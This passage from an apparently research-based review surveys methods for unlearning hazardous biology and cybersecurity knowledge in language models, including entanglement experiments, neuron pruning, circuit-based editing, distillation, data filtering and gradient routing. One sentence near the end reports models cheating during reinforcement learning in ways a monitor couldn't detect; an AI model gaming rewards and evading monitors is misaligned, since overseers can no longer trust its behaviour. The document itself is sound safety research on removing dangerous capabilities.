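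A comparison is fair only if the models have forgotten the same amount. The researchers therefore ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds, and compared the models at the point where their loss on biology had risen by 0.4. A rise of that size means that the probability a model typically gives to the correct next token has fallen by about a third. They measured collateral damage as the rise in loss on text that the model should still predict well.

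| Method | Cost on retained topics, separated models against the ordinary one | Cost on adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times lower | about 4 times lower |
| WDR | about 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | about 4 times lower | no clear order |

Under WGA and RMU, the model with better separation therefore suffered about three-quarters less damage to retained topics than the ordinary model. Under WDR, the reduction was less than a quarter and could be noise. RMU did very little damage in any model, about a hundredth as much as WDR, so its fourfold reduction is small in absolute terms.

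The one exception was the model with 20% gradient routing. Under RMU, it suffered about as little collateral damage as the separated models, although it belonged to the entangled group by all three measures. With damage this small, the exception may be due to chance, or gradient routing may reduce the damage in some way that the measures of entanglement don't capture.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone, because a different training procedure may also change other properties of the model. One likely candidate is localisation, or how few places the knowledge occupies. Gradient routing concentrates biology in a small set of parameters, and knowledge stored in a few places might be easier to remove even if it shared those places with other topics. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of entanglement. But it rules out differences in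 the data or the unlearning method as explanations, which earlier work couldn't, so it is the best evidence so far that shared structure in language models causes some of the damage.

The adjacent topics most closely match the problem in safety work, where a developer wants to remove a model's ability to help with work on dangerous pathogens but keep its ability to help with medicine. Unlearning damaged these topics more than it damaged the retained ones, partly because none of the methods trained on them. Only WGA gave a clear result on the adjacent topics.

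The experiment also tested topics, and skills may behave differently. It measured knowledge of biology by how well a model predicts encyclopedia articles on the subject. It measured entanglement by how far apart the model's final-layer activations are for passages on two topics, which doesn't show whether the model used the same components to process them. Two skills could produce well-separated activations in the final layer and still depend on the same attention heads in earlier layers. Nobody has yet run this experiment on a skill such as planning or debugging, and models of this size probably couldn't do either well enough to test.

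### How far the damage depends on the method

Other evidence suggests that the unlearning method matters more than the model. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how damage from unlearning hazardous biology spreads to other subjects. They extracted 584 topics from the biosecurity questions in the WMDP test. For each topic, they retrieved up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles, ordered by similarity, and used a language model to write five multiple-choice questions per article. This produced 352,961 questions, each at a known distance from the target.

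In tests of eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy always fell most near the target and less further away, but the pattern of decline varied by method. After Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from the target. After gradient difference (a balanced form of gradient ascent) and Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), it stayed low at every distance. Parts shared only by biology and related subjects can't easily explain damage to unrelated subjects. These two methods may have damaged parts that nearly every task needs, or they may simply be imprecise.

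*RippleBench* also tested ELM on three other models and RMU on one of them. The curves were nearly identical to those from Llama, so the paper concludes that the pattern of damage depends mainly on the method. The model made a large difference in the controlled experiment, but the models in *RippleBench* may be about equally entangled, because they all came from ordinary training on mostly English text. A developer would gain little by switching among such models, but could gain a lot from a model trained to keep the topics apart.

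Rinberg and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much less on questions about the closest topics than on the WMDP questions themselves. The methods had damaged knowledge of subjects far from the target while leaving much of the most closely related knowledge intact. At least some of the damage was therefore not a result of thorough removal, and a better method could in principle avoid it.

### Forecasting the damage

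If damage depends on how the forget set relates to everything else, a developer might be able to predict it before unlearning. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using three methods: plain gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO, a gentler relative of gradient ascent) and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own output with the unwanted tokens made less likely.

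They measured damage by the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics. The order was the same for every combination of model and method, but NPO and UNDIAL did far less damage than gradient ascent. Because a rise in perplexity doesn't prove that a model has lost facts, the researchers also gave Llama a multiple-choice quiz after gradient ascent. The quiz confirmed that there was damage outside the forget set, but it was milder than the rise in perplexity suggested. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics.

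For the forecast, they defined the share of the effect that leaks from a forget set $f$ to another set of passages $e$:

$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

A value of 0 means no damage to $e$, and a value of 1 means as much damage as to the forget set. Three kinds of statistical model were trained to predict $\rho$ from 80 features of the two texts, such as their length, vocabulary and distance in meaning. The features came from the text and a separate embedding model, so the predictions did not use the language model's internals.

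On a topic that the forecasters hadn't seen in training, the best of the three explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in $\rho$, depending on the language model and unlearning method. These figures somewhat overstate the forecasters' accuracy because they cover only one topic and the best forecaster was picked after the results were known. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the best forecaster explained 75% and the worst 26%. Su and colleagues also report how well the forecasts rank the damage, but two parts of their paper give very different correlations for what appears to be the same test.

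The most useful feature for the forecast was the distance between the average embeddings of the two texts, and closer texts suffered more damage. This fits the idea that similar subjects share structure inside a model, but doesn't test it, because similar passages also share words and phrases that gradient ascent makes less likely. The forecast can still help decide which harmless subjects to test after unlearning or add to the retain set beforehand. Su and colleagues did not test RMU, and warn that methods that act on a model's internal representations may behave differently.

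### Forecasting what survives

Entanglement might also affect which facts a model still reveals after it was supposed to forget them. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this leakage with facts about Harry Potter and about US senators from 2000 to 2010, in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They measured entanglement in the source texts. For each subject, they drew a network that links names appearing in the same chapter or article, and chose a few central names as anchors. A prompt's score is

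$$\sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

where $n$ runs over the names in the prompt, $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt uses the name, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between it and the nearest anchor. A prompt scores highly if it mentions many names close to the centre of the network.

Before unlearning, the models recalled facts more often for prompts with high scores, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The study then tested two unlearning methods. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains a model to continue the unwanted text with generic replacements. It left the correlation weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on retained text. It made the correlation negative for every model and both subjects, at −0.14 to −0.25, so better-connected facts were now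 less likely to be recalled.

Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. If so, sharing weights makes a fact harder to remove with a shallow method but easier to remove with a more invasive one. The same mechanism could explain collateral damage, since a harmless fact that used those weights would be affected just as often. The researchers didn't test harmless facts in this way.

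They tried to show that entanglement causes the change in recall by rewriting prompts to raise or lower the score while keeping the meaning similar, then testing the same unlearned models again. Raising low scores increased recall from 11% to 69% after WHP and reduced it from 13% to 4% after GA+KL. Lowering high scores reduced recall from 74% to 12% after WHP and increased it from 37% to 62% after GA+KL. But the rewrites also changed how much the prompts hinted at the answer. In one, "a spell" became a named spell, cast at a named place during a named battle. Extra hints could explain the higher recall after WHP, though not the lower recall after GA+KL. The experiment also changes only the prompts, not the model's internal structure, so it is weaker evidence about shared structure than the experiment with six models.

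Finally, the researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a model would still recall a fact, using the score, the unlearning method, the model's size and the style of the prompt. They report the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen recalled fact above a randomly chosen forgotten one, where guessing gives 0.5. On new prompts about the same two subjects, the best classifier reached 0.83. When they trained a simpler one on Harry Potter and tested it on senators, or the reverse, it reached only 0.65 to 0.69. A developer unlearning a new hazardous subject would also be applying the classifier to a subject it wasn't trained on, and would have to check for leakage directly after unlearning.

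## Can one skill be cut out while the skills that share its parts survive?

To remove a skill without damaging others, a developer can look for parts, or directions inside shared parts, that only that skill uses. The developer can also train a new model that never learns the skill. Researchers have tried all three approaches, but comparing their results requires a standard for when a skill is really gone.

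### What would count as removing a skill

Under the strict definition of unlearning, the result should match a model retrained without the forget set. Yoon and colleagues apply this definition to what they call derived capabilities, which are abilities that extend beyond the examples in the forget set but that a model plausibly owes to it, perhaps in combination with its other training data. In their main example, a company trains a model on mathematical reasoning taken without permission from another company's model, and later has to unlearn it. The model could refuse every question in that dataset and still be better at mathematics because of it. Under the strict definition, it also has to lose the improvement on new problems, to the extent that a retrained model would lack it. It should still keep everything the retrained model can do.

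Testing whether a skill has been removed therefore requires new tasks that depend on the skill, and a reference model to compare with the edited one. Yoon and colleagues also recommend comparing the two models in a relearning test.

A hazardous skill rarely has a dataset of its own. A model learns to plan experiments or find software flaws from many texts, most of them harmless. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, address this with an "oracle", a model trained on the same data minus everything directly related to the unwanted capability. By their standard, an unlearned model has lost the skill if it performs like the oracle and takes as long to relearn the skill. But if a model can learn the hazardous skill from harmless text alone, the oracle has it too, so an unlearned model can meet the standard and still be dangerous.

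Training an oracle is also expensive, so researchers have usually judged their methods by test scores instead.

### Deleting neurons, adjusting them or blocking the answer

The most literal way to cut out a skill is to delete the neurons that matter most to it. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried this with coding. Their method, selective pruning, measures the average size of each neuron's activity on a forget set $F$ of code and a retain set $R$ of general text. If $I(D, n)$ is that average for neuron $n$ on dataset $D$, the neuron's score is

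$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(F, n)}{I(R, n) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. They set the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest scores to zero, recalculated the scores and repeated the process. Recalculating matters because other neurons can take over the work of the deleted ones. A neuron that general text uses as much as code does gets a low score, so the method spares it until the more specialised neurons run out.

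In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, lowering accuracy at predicting code by about 80% also lowered accuracy on general text by about 20%. When the drop on general text was held to 5%, accuracy on code fell by only about 35%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, as one would expect if closely related skills share more neurons.

Selective pruning did much worse when Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tested it in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*. It could remove school mathematics and keep Python coding, but when they tried the reverse, deleting just 0.01% of the neurons made the model produce nonsense. They suspect that the two skills share neurons, and two neurons they examined in a small Gemma model responded to both numbers and programming keywords. Sharing alone can't explain why only one direction failed, because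 the two skills share the same neurons whichever one is being removed. A few neurons that scored as specific to coding were probably needed to produce any coherent text.

Their own method, Neuron Adjust, leaves a neuron in place and changes its activity only when that activity looks typical of the unwanted skill. They record the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the neuron's input on the forget set and on the retain set. When the model runs, they calculate how likely the current value $v$ would be under each of the two distributions, $p_F$ and $p_R$. If $v$ fits the retain set better, they leave it alone. Otherwise, with probability $p_F / (p_F + p_R)$, they replace it with

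$$v' = \mu_R - \sigma_R \, \frac{v - \mu_F}{\sigma_F}$$

The new value is as many standard deviations from the retain average as the old one was from the forget average, but on the opposite side. In principle, this means a shared neuron can still be used for harmless tasks. The method could remove reading comprehension in English, Spanish or Hindi fairly cleanly, but removing it in German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also significantly damaged at least one other language. The researchers suggest that the model uses the same neuron values for several of these languages.

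Neuron Adjust treats each neuron separately, while Key Space Detection, from the same paper, uses the whole pattern of activity in the last MLP block. It measures the average and standard deviation of each neuron's activity on the forget questions, then defines a box that extends $\alpha$ standard deviations to either side of every average. If a new question produces activity inside the box, the program discards the model's answer and prints "Your query is not valid." In Llama 3 8B, a box with $\alpha$ between 15 and 20 contained the activity from all the mathematics questions and none of the coding ones.

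Key Space Detection reduced performance on the target skill by more than 80% on most tasks, while performance on other skills and on MMLU fell by less than 10%. These figures are somewhat better than the method's typical results, because the researchers reported the best of three runs for each experiment.

Key Space Detection spares shared parts because it doesn't change the model. The skill remains in the weights, and anyone who has them can leave out the check. Yoon and colleagues class such methods as external filters. The method also works only if unwanted questions are easy to recognise. School mathematics problems and Python exercises look very different, but a dangerous question about a pathogen may produce much the same activity as a legitimate one. Li, Sun and Weng acknowledge that removing one skill while keeping a highly dependent one would need a finer-grained analysis. They also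 warn that a box may block some harmless questions if the unwanted ones form an irregular cluster.

### Sorting parts by which skills need them

Selective pruning scores each neuron without considering how neurons work together. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses circuits to take this into account. The method finds one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, then works out how the parts of each circuit combine. Some steps work only if all their inputs do (an AND gate), while others need just one working input (an OR gate). The method turns both circuits into a logical formula that requires the forget circuit to fail and the retain circuit to work. A satisfiability solver then searches for values that make the formula true, and these values determine which parts to keep and which to change.

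Suppose a hazardous skill needs both parts a and b, and a harmless skill needs a. The solver keeps a and marks b as a "forget neuron". Now suppose instead that the hazardous skill can use either a or b. Both would have to change to stop it, but the harmless skill still needs a. No value for a satisfies the formula, so a is a "conflict neuron". Chen and colleagues call these parts neurons, although the nodes of their circuits are components such as MLP blocks and the matrices inside attention heads.

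They fine-tune the forget neurons on the forget set alone, then fine-tune the conflict neurons on both sets to reach a compromise between them. They leave everything else unchanged.

Chen and colleagues found that conflict was common. They used the cybersecurity questions from the WMDP test as the forget set and one of four narrow language tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, as the retain set. In Zephyr-7B, 32–44% of the neurons were in conflict, and only 4–16% mattered to the forget set alone. After unlearning, the share in conflict fell to 16–35%. They conclude that their method separates the two circuits. But the model responds differently to the forget questions after unlearning, so the forget circuit found then may partly describe how the model produces its new answers.

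The method protected the task in the retain set but little else. With sentiment as the retain set, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 55.5% to 26.7%, which is close to guessing. Accuracy on sentiment rose from 72.7% to 91.0%, presumably because the model had trained on it. Average accuracy on seven unrelated tests fell from 62.4% to 38.8%, and the seven competing methods all did slightly worse. Adding more tasks to the retain set improved general ability, but the model forgot less because more neurons came into conflict. This would be expected if harmless skills together use nearly everything the hazardous skill needs.

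Changing the conflict neurons also caused most of the forgetting. Without the first stage, which trains only the forget neurons, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions still fell by about 24 points, compared with 29 for the full method. The conflict group was about twelve times as large as the forget group in this case, which may partly explain its effect. But a developer who avoided changing shared neurons would have had few neurons left to change.

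Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, compared the two policies. They scored each MLP neuron by how much it contributes to answers from the forget set, then let unlearning change only the attention layers and the high-scoring neurons. The model kept slightly more of what it was supposed to keep when they included neurons that also mattered to the retain set than when they excluded them. They describe the difference as "not quite significant", so avoiding shared neurons brought no visible benefit, but the result doesn't show that changing them is better. The test used OLMo-1B and a benchmark whose forget and retain sets contain very similar examples. When the sets are this similar, the neurons that matter only to the forget set may hold too little of the target, so training has to change them and the attention layers more to get the same effect.

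### Does locating a skill help to remove it?

The results from CLUE and SIMU are often read as support for localisation, the idea that developers should find where knowledge is stored and edit only there. Both methods did less collateral damage than methods that change every weight. SIMU restricts training to selected neurons. Compared with the same training without that restriction, it preserved the knowledge meant to be kept 5–6% better on Llama 2 7B and 1–2% better on OLMo-1B. It selected only about 1% of the MLP neurons in Llama but 70–90% in OLMo. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that SIMU helped more in Llama because the target knowledge was more concentrated there.

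A simpler explanation is that changing fewer weights does less damage, wherever those weights are. Comparing a localised method with one that changes all the weights can't rule this out. A better control would restrict training to the same number of randomly chosen neurons. CLUE is also not very local, since it changed more than half of the model's parameters.

Localisation can limit the damage without removing the target. For its main results, CLUE trained the model to give preset responses to the forget questions, and Yoon and colleagues regard this kind of training as teaching a model to abstain. SIMU left OLMo-1B answering forget questions with an endless string of "16"s, whereas a model that had never seen the relevant text would have guessed a plausible name or date. A "16" also appeared in the middle of a street name in an answer that the model was meant to keep.

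### Editing only the directions that aren't shared

A developer can also leave the neurons as they are and choose the direction of the edit. Suppose the vector $a$ enters a weight matrix during unlearning, and $g$ is the gradient at the matrix's output. The change to the matrix is then proportional to $g a^\top$. When a different input $b$ arrives later, the change shifts the output by an amount proportional to

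$$(g a^\top)\, b = g\,(a \cdot b)$$

The more $a$ and $b$ overlap, the more unlearning one thing affects the other. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) found a great deal of overlap even between separate facts. In Llama 3.2 1B, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France also disrupted the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly by the paper's measure. Most of the model's activity on a sentence about France's capital represents things more general than France, such as what a capital is or that an answer should follow the word "is".

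CIR removes this common part before it calculates the update. The researchers collect the vectors that enter each MLP block across the forget set and find their average direction $\hat{m}$. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions $p_1, \dots, p_k$ along which the vectors vary most. Each vector loses its component along all of these:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat{m})\,\hat{m}, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot p_i)\, p_i$$

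They do the same to the gradients and calculate the update from what remains. They use 24 directions for activations and 36 for gradients, and recompute them after every pass through the data because the model changes as it unlearns. They assume that whatever many texts have in common is irrelevant to the target.

The researchers tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with facts from the WMDP questions, and stopped unlearning once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. At that limit, older methods had lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the researchers allowed them a rise of 3%. They then fine-tuned each model on other facts from the same field, as Deeb and Roger had done, and measured how much of the drop in accuracy remained. The remaining drop was 80 times as large with CIR as with the best older method on biology, and 30 times as large on cybersecurity. These ratios are large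 partly because the remaining drop with the older methods was close to zero. A version of CIR that didn't train on a retain set left accuracy at 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity after fine-tuning, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Sondej and Yang also followed 50 unlearning runs past the 0.1% limit. Fine-tuning did not restore what a model had forgotten before reaching the limit, but it usually restored what the model forgot later. They think unlearning past the limit mostly breaks general representations, which training on any related text can repair. This could explain why Deeb and Roger, who allowed 5% damage, recovered nearly everything.

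Sondej and Yang have shown that CIR works on facts, but their question set did not test skills. They warn that the method may not suit tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose internal representations are often active when a model processes ordinary text. Skills probably have the same problem. For example, finding an exploitable flaw involves tracing what a program does, but most programming does too. CIR would therefore treat that step as irrelevant and protect it. It could then edit only the parts of the hazardous skill that are rare elsewhere, and there may be few of them.

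A developer who removes a topic in one language won't necessarily remove it in others, even if the model uses similar circuits across languages. In the same experiments, unlearning the fact about Paris in English had about half as strong an effect in German and Spanish, but only 16% as strong an effect in Russian and 4% in Portuguese.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, applies a similar idea to dual-use requests. He used a dataset that pairs each hazardous request with a legitimate one from the same field. He ran the legitimate requests through the model and found the directions that account for 95% of the size of their activity at a given layer. If the columns of $V$ are these directions, he replaces any planned weight change $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W P$, where

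$$P = I - V V^\top$$

The edit has no effect on any activity $h$ made up entirely of these directions, because $Ph = 0$. There still seemed to be plenty of room for editing, since the legitimate requests took up on average only 8% of the dimensions in the attention outputs of the last quarter of the layers.

Ronchetti then applied gradient ascent to hazardous cybersecurity text under this constraint. The table gives the results before and after.

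| Model | Hazardous requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Qwen and Gemma refused more hazardous requests afterwards but kept almost all their knowledge. SmolLM3 rarely refused anything before or after. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and its general knowledge fell even further. When Ronchetti increased the share of activity protected on legitimate requests to 99%, Granite's MMLU score recovered to 43.3%, but its cybersecurity score also rose, to 33.3%. He concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusal and doesn't erase the underlying facts.

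All four models still answered at least 99.6% of the legitimate requests, but this measure counts any answer that isn't a refusal, regardless of quality. The many free dimensions also didn't make the two kinds of knowledge separable. An edit can use a free direction only to the extent that hazardous text produces activity along it, and much of the hazardous knowledge probably lies along the protected directions.

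### Copying the model without the skill

Lee and colleagues discard the old weights entirely. They start from a model that can do all four arithmetic operations and try to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. This is a good test of whether skills that share parts can be separated, because Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on the number helix suggests that models represent numbers in the same way for addition and, to some extent, for multiplication.

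The researchers trained the original model on arithmetic problems and English text. They trained a second model, the oracle, in the same way, but replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English. Then they trained the original model to imitate the oracle's output on all four operations until the two gave nearly identical answers. Judged by its output, the original model had unlearned multiplication and division without damage to its other skills. But when they fine-tuned the models on multiplication and division for 500 steps, the original model relearned both skills quickly and the oracle much more slowly. A new network with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same oracle, relearned them at close to the oracle's speed.

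A developer usually has no oracle to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore unlearned multiplication and division with one of three ordinary methods, then trained a new network to imitate the unlearned network's output, a process called distillation. Under fine-tuning, the skills came back quickly in the unlearned network but substantially more slowly in the distilled one, in some cases almost as slowly as in the oracle. The pattern was the same when they removed Korean from a small model trained on Korean and English.

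Distillation protected better against relearning when the initial unlearning had worked better. The best unlearning method, which trains the model to be maximally uncertain about unwanted answers, left accuracy at 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left accuracy at 62% and 6.8%, respectively. The network distilled from the RMU model resisted relearning less well, though still better than without distillation.

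These results help explain why unlearned skills come back so quickly. The oracle can add and subtract, so it should already have the parts that multiplication shares with addition. If fast relearning came mainly from those shared parts, the oracle should have learned multiplication quickly too. Most of the imitator's advantage therefore probably came from something specific to multiplication that was still in its weights, which would mean the unlearning was too shallow in this case. This argument isn't conclusive, because a model that learns all four operations together may develop shared parts that suit multiplication better than those of a model that learned only to add and subtract.

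Distillation is expensive because it means training a network almost from the beginning. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it. If $\theta$ stands for its weights and $N$ for random noise, the new network starts from

$$(1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha \beta N$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy and $\beta$ scales the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the network to match the unlearned model's output. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing cost. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a label for everything. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so they could unlearn first at little extra cost.

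These were small models, and arithmetic has unusually clear boundaries. A developer can write a multiplication problem that contains no addition problem, but can't as easily collect examples of dangerous laboratory planning that contain no ordinary planning. If the first step also suppresses harmless planning, the distilled model will lack that too.

### When low collateral damage is a bad sign

A method that only suppresses a skill can leave shared parts alone, so it might do little collateral damage because it removes so little. Several results fit this explanation. Key Space Detection hardly affected other skills and removed nothing from the weights. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning did little damage to the models that kept their hazardous knowledge, but a lot to the one model that lost some of it. RMU did very little damage in the experiment with six specially trained models, and fine-tuning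 easily reverses it. Lee and colleagues' imitator is the clearest case, because it matched the oracle on everything the researchers wanted to keep and still had most of what it needed to do multiplication.

Low damage doesn't always mean suppression. In Sondej and Yang's runs, the forgetting produced by CIR caused almost no damage and lasted, while fine-tuning reversed forgetting that had caused more damage.

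The two patterns are compatible if what a method changes matters more than how much damage it does. Blocking the output and precisely editing a rare fact both do little damage because they leave shared parts alone, but only the edit removes anything. An imprecise edit breaks shared parts, which lowers scores on both harmless and hazardous tests until further training repairs those parts. High damage is therefore not evidence of thorough removal either. CLUE reduced cybersecurity accuracy almost to the level of guessing, but it also reduced general accuracy by 17–24 points, so some of the apparent forgetting may be a general loss of competence.

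A developer can distinguish these cases for facts with Deeb and Roger's relearning test, and for a skill by comparing the model with an oracle. Lee and colleagues could make that comparison because their models were small enough to train twice. A developer of a large model could approximate this by training two small models, one with the hazardous material and one without, and checking whether unlearning brings the first to the level of the second. This would test the unlearning method but not the large model, which may share parts between skills differently.

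## Can training keep hazardous knowledge in separate parts from the start?

Before training a model, a developer can leave hazardous text out of the training data, or let the model learn from it only in reserved parameters that she can delete later. She then doesn't have to search for a hazardous skill among shared parts. In the earlier example, where a hazardous skill needs parts a, b, c and d, the second approach tries to ensure that a part like d exists and that no harmless skill comes to depend on it.

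### Leaving the text out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering hazardous biology out of training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter. The filter searches each document for technical terms taken from the biology papers in the WMDP forget set. Documents with at least two of these terms go to a small classifier, which determines whether they are removed. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training. In the strongest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two terms, which was more than 8% of the total.

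The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions posed without a list of options, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activity on hazardous text, as RMU does. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it gave the filtered models none of the hazardous knowledge.

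O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the main obstacle for an attacker, because someone who can run 100 training steps can probably run several thousand more. They don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms.

Filtering didn't stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models on these questions with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They lacked the facts but could still read a technical passage and apply it, a skill they had presumably learned from many harmless documents. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

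O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not tendencies such as toxicity. General skills, which models learn mostly from harmless text, are probably as hard to filter out as tendencies.

More precise filtering may not solve this. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. This method gives a better trade-off and becomes more effective as models grow. But the paper calls filtering a "blunt instrument", because the classifier flags tokens related to a dangerous subject, which may not be the tokens that teach a dangerous capability.

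Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of hazardous documents, but at that setting only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A looser setting would remove less harmless text but miss more hazardous text, which the model would then learn from.

### Reserving parameters for hazardous text

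Gradient routing is meant to tolerate such mistakes. In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) limited which weights a text could change by multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. The model learns as usual where the mask is 1 and learns nothing from the text where it is 0.

Their largest test used a model with 700 million parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and routed what the model learned from them to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The neurons had evidently become useful for general text too, probably because ordinary text could also train them. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 steps of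 training on web text and tried to restore its virology knowledge with 20 steps on two hazardous passages. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology papers and only 0.03 above it on web text.

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the hazardous subject and treats three kinds of text differently:

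| Training text | Parameters used to predict it | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Reserved only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled harmless | General only | General only |

For labelled hazardous text, SGTM calculates the whole gradient, then sets the part for the general parameters to zero before updating the weights. The original method instead blocks gradients at the model's activations, which also disturbs learning in earlier layers and still lets hazardous text change some general weights. For labelled harmless text, SGTM switches the reserved parameters off, so the model has to learn to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

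### Why unlabelled text ends up in the same place

Unlabelled hazardous text (the second row of the table) can change any parameter, but in practice it mostly changes the reserved ones. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They explain that the labelled text builds features in the reserved region that are useful for the whole subject. These features also help the model predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which reduces its errors on that text. Since errors drive learning, the model is then unlikely to learn the same features again elsewhere.

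In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, that dimension was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although none of these had been routed. If their explanation is right, absorption is a kind of reuse, in which a model that already has a useful feature relies on it instead of building another. Reuse makes a hazardous skill hard to remove from a finished model, but it would then help a developer collect that skill in one place during training.

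Shilov and colleagues tested absorption by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing the Spanish. Their largest model had 64 million parameters, and they reserved one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. They then switched off all masking and measured how strongly each language would change each group of parameters. Relative to their size, the reserved parameters received much larger updates from Spanish than the general ones did. But the general parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so the researchers suspect that the direction of the updates, and not only their size, helps explain why the general parameters learned so little Spanish.

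To measure what got through, they defined leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Under filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With deletion, leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Spanish is an easy target, though, because so many of its words never appear in English stories, while hazardous and harmless biology share most of their vocabulary.

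Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, reported a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. In small test environments, deleting the reserved parameters also suppressed forms of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect.

### Removing biology from an encyclopedia

Shilov and colleagues also used SGTM to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated a penalty, which is how much less computing an ordinary model would need to do equally well. A 38% penalty, for example, means an ordinary model could match the result with 62% of the computing.

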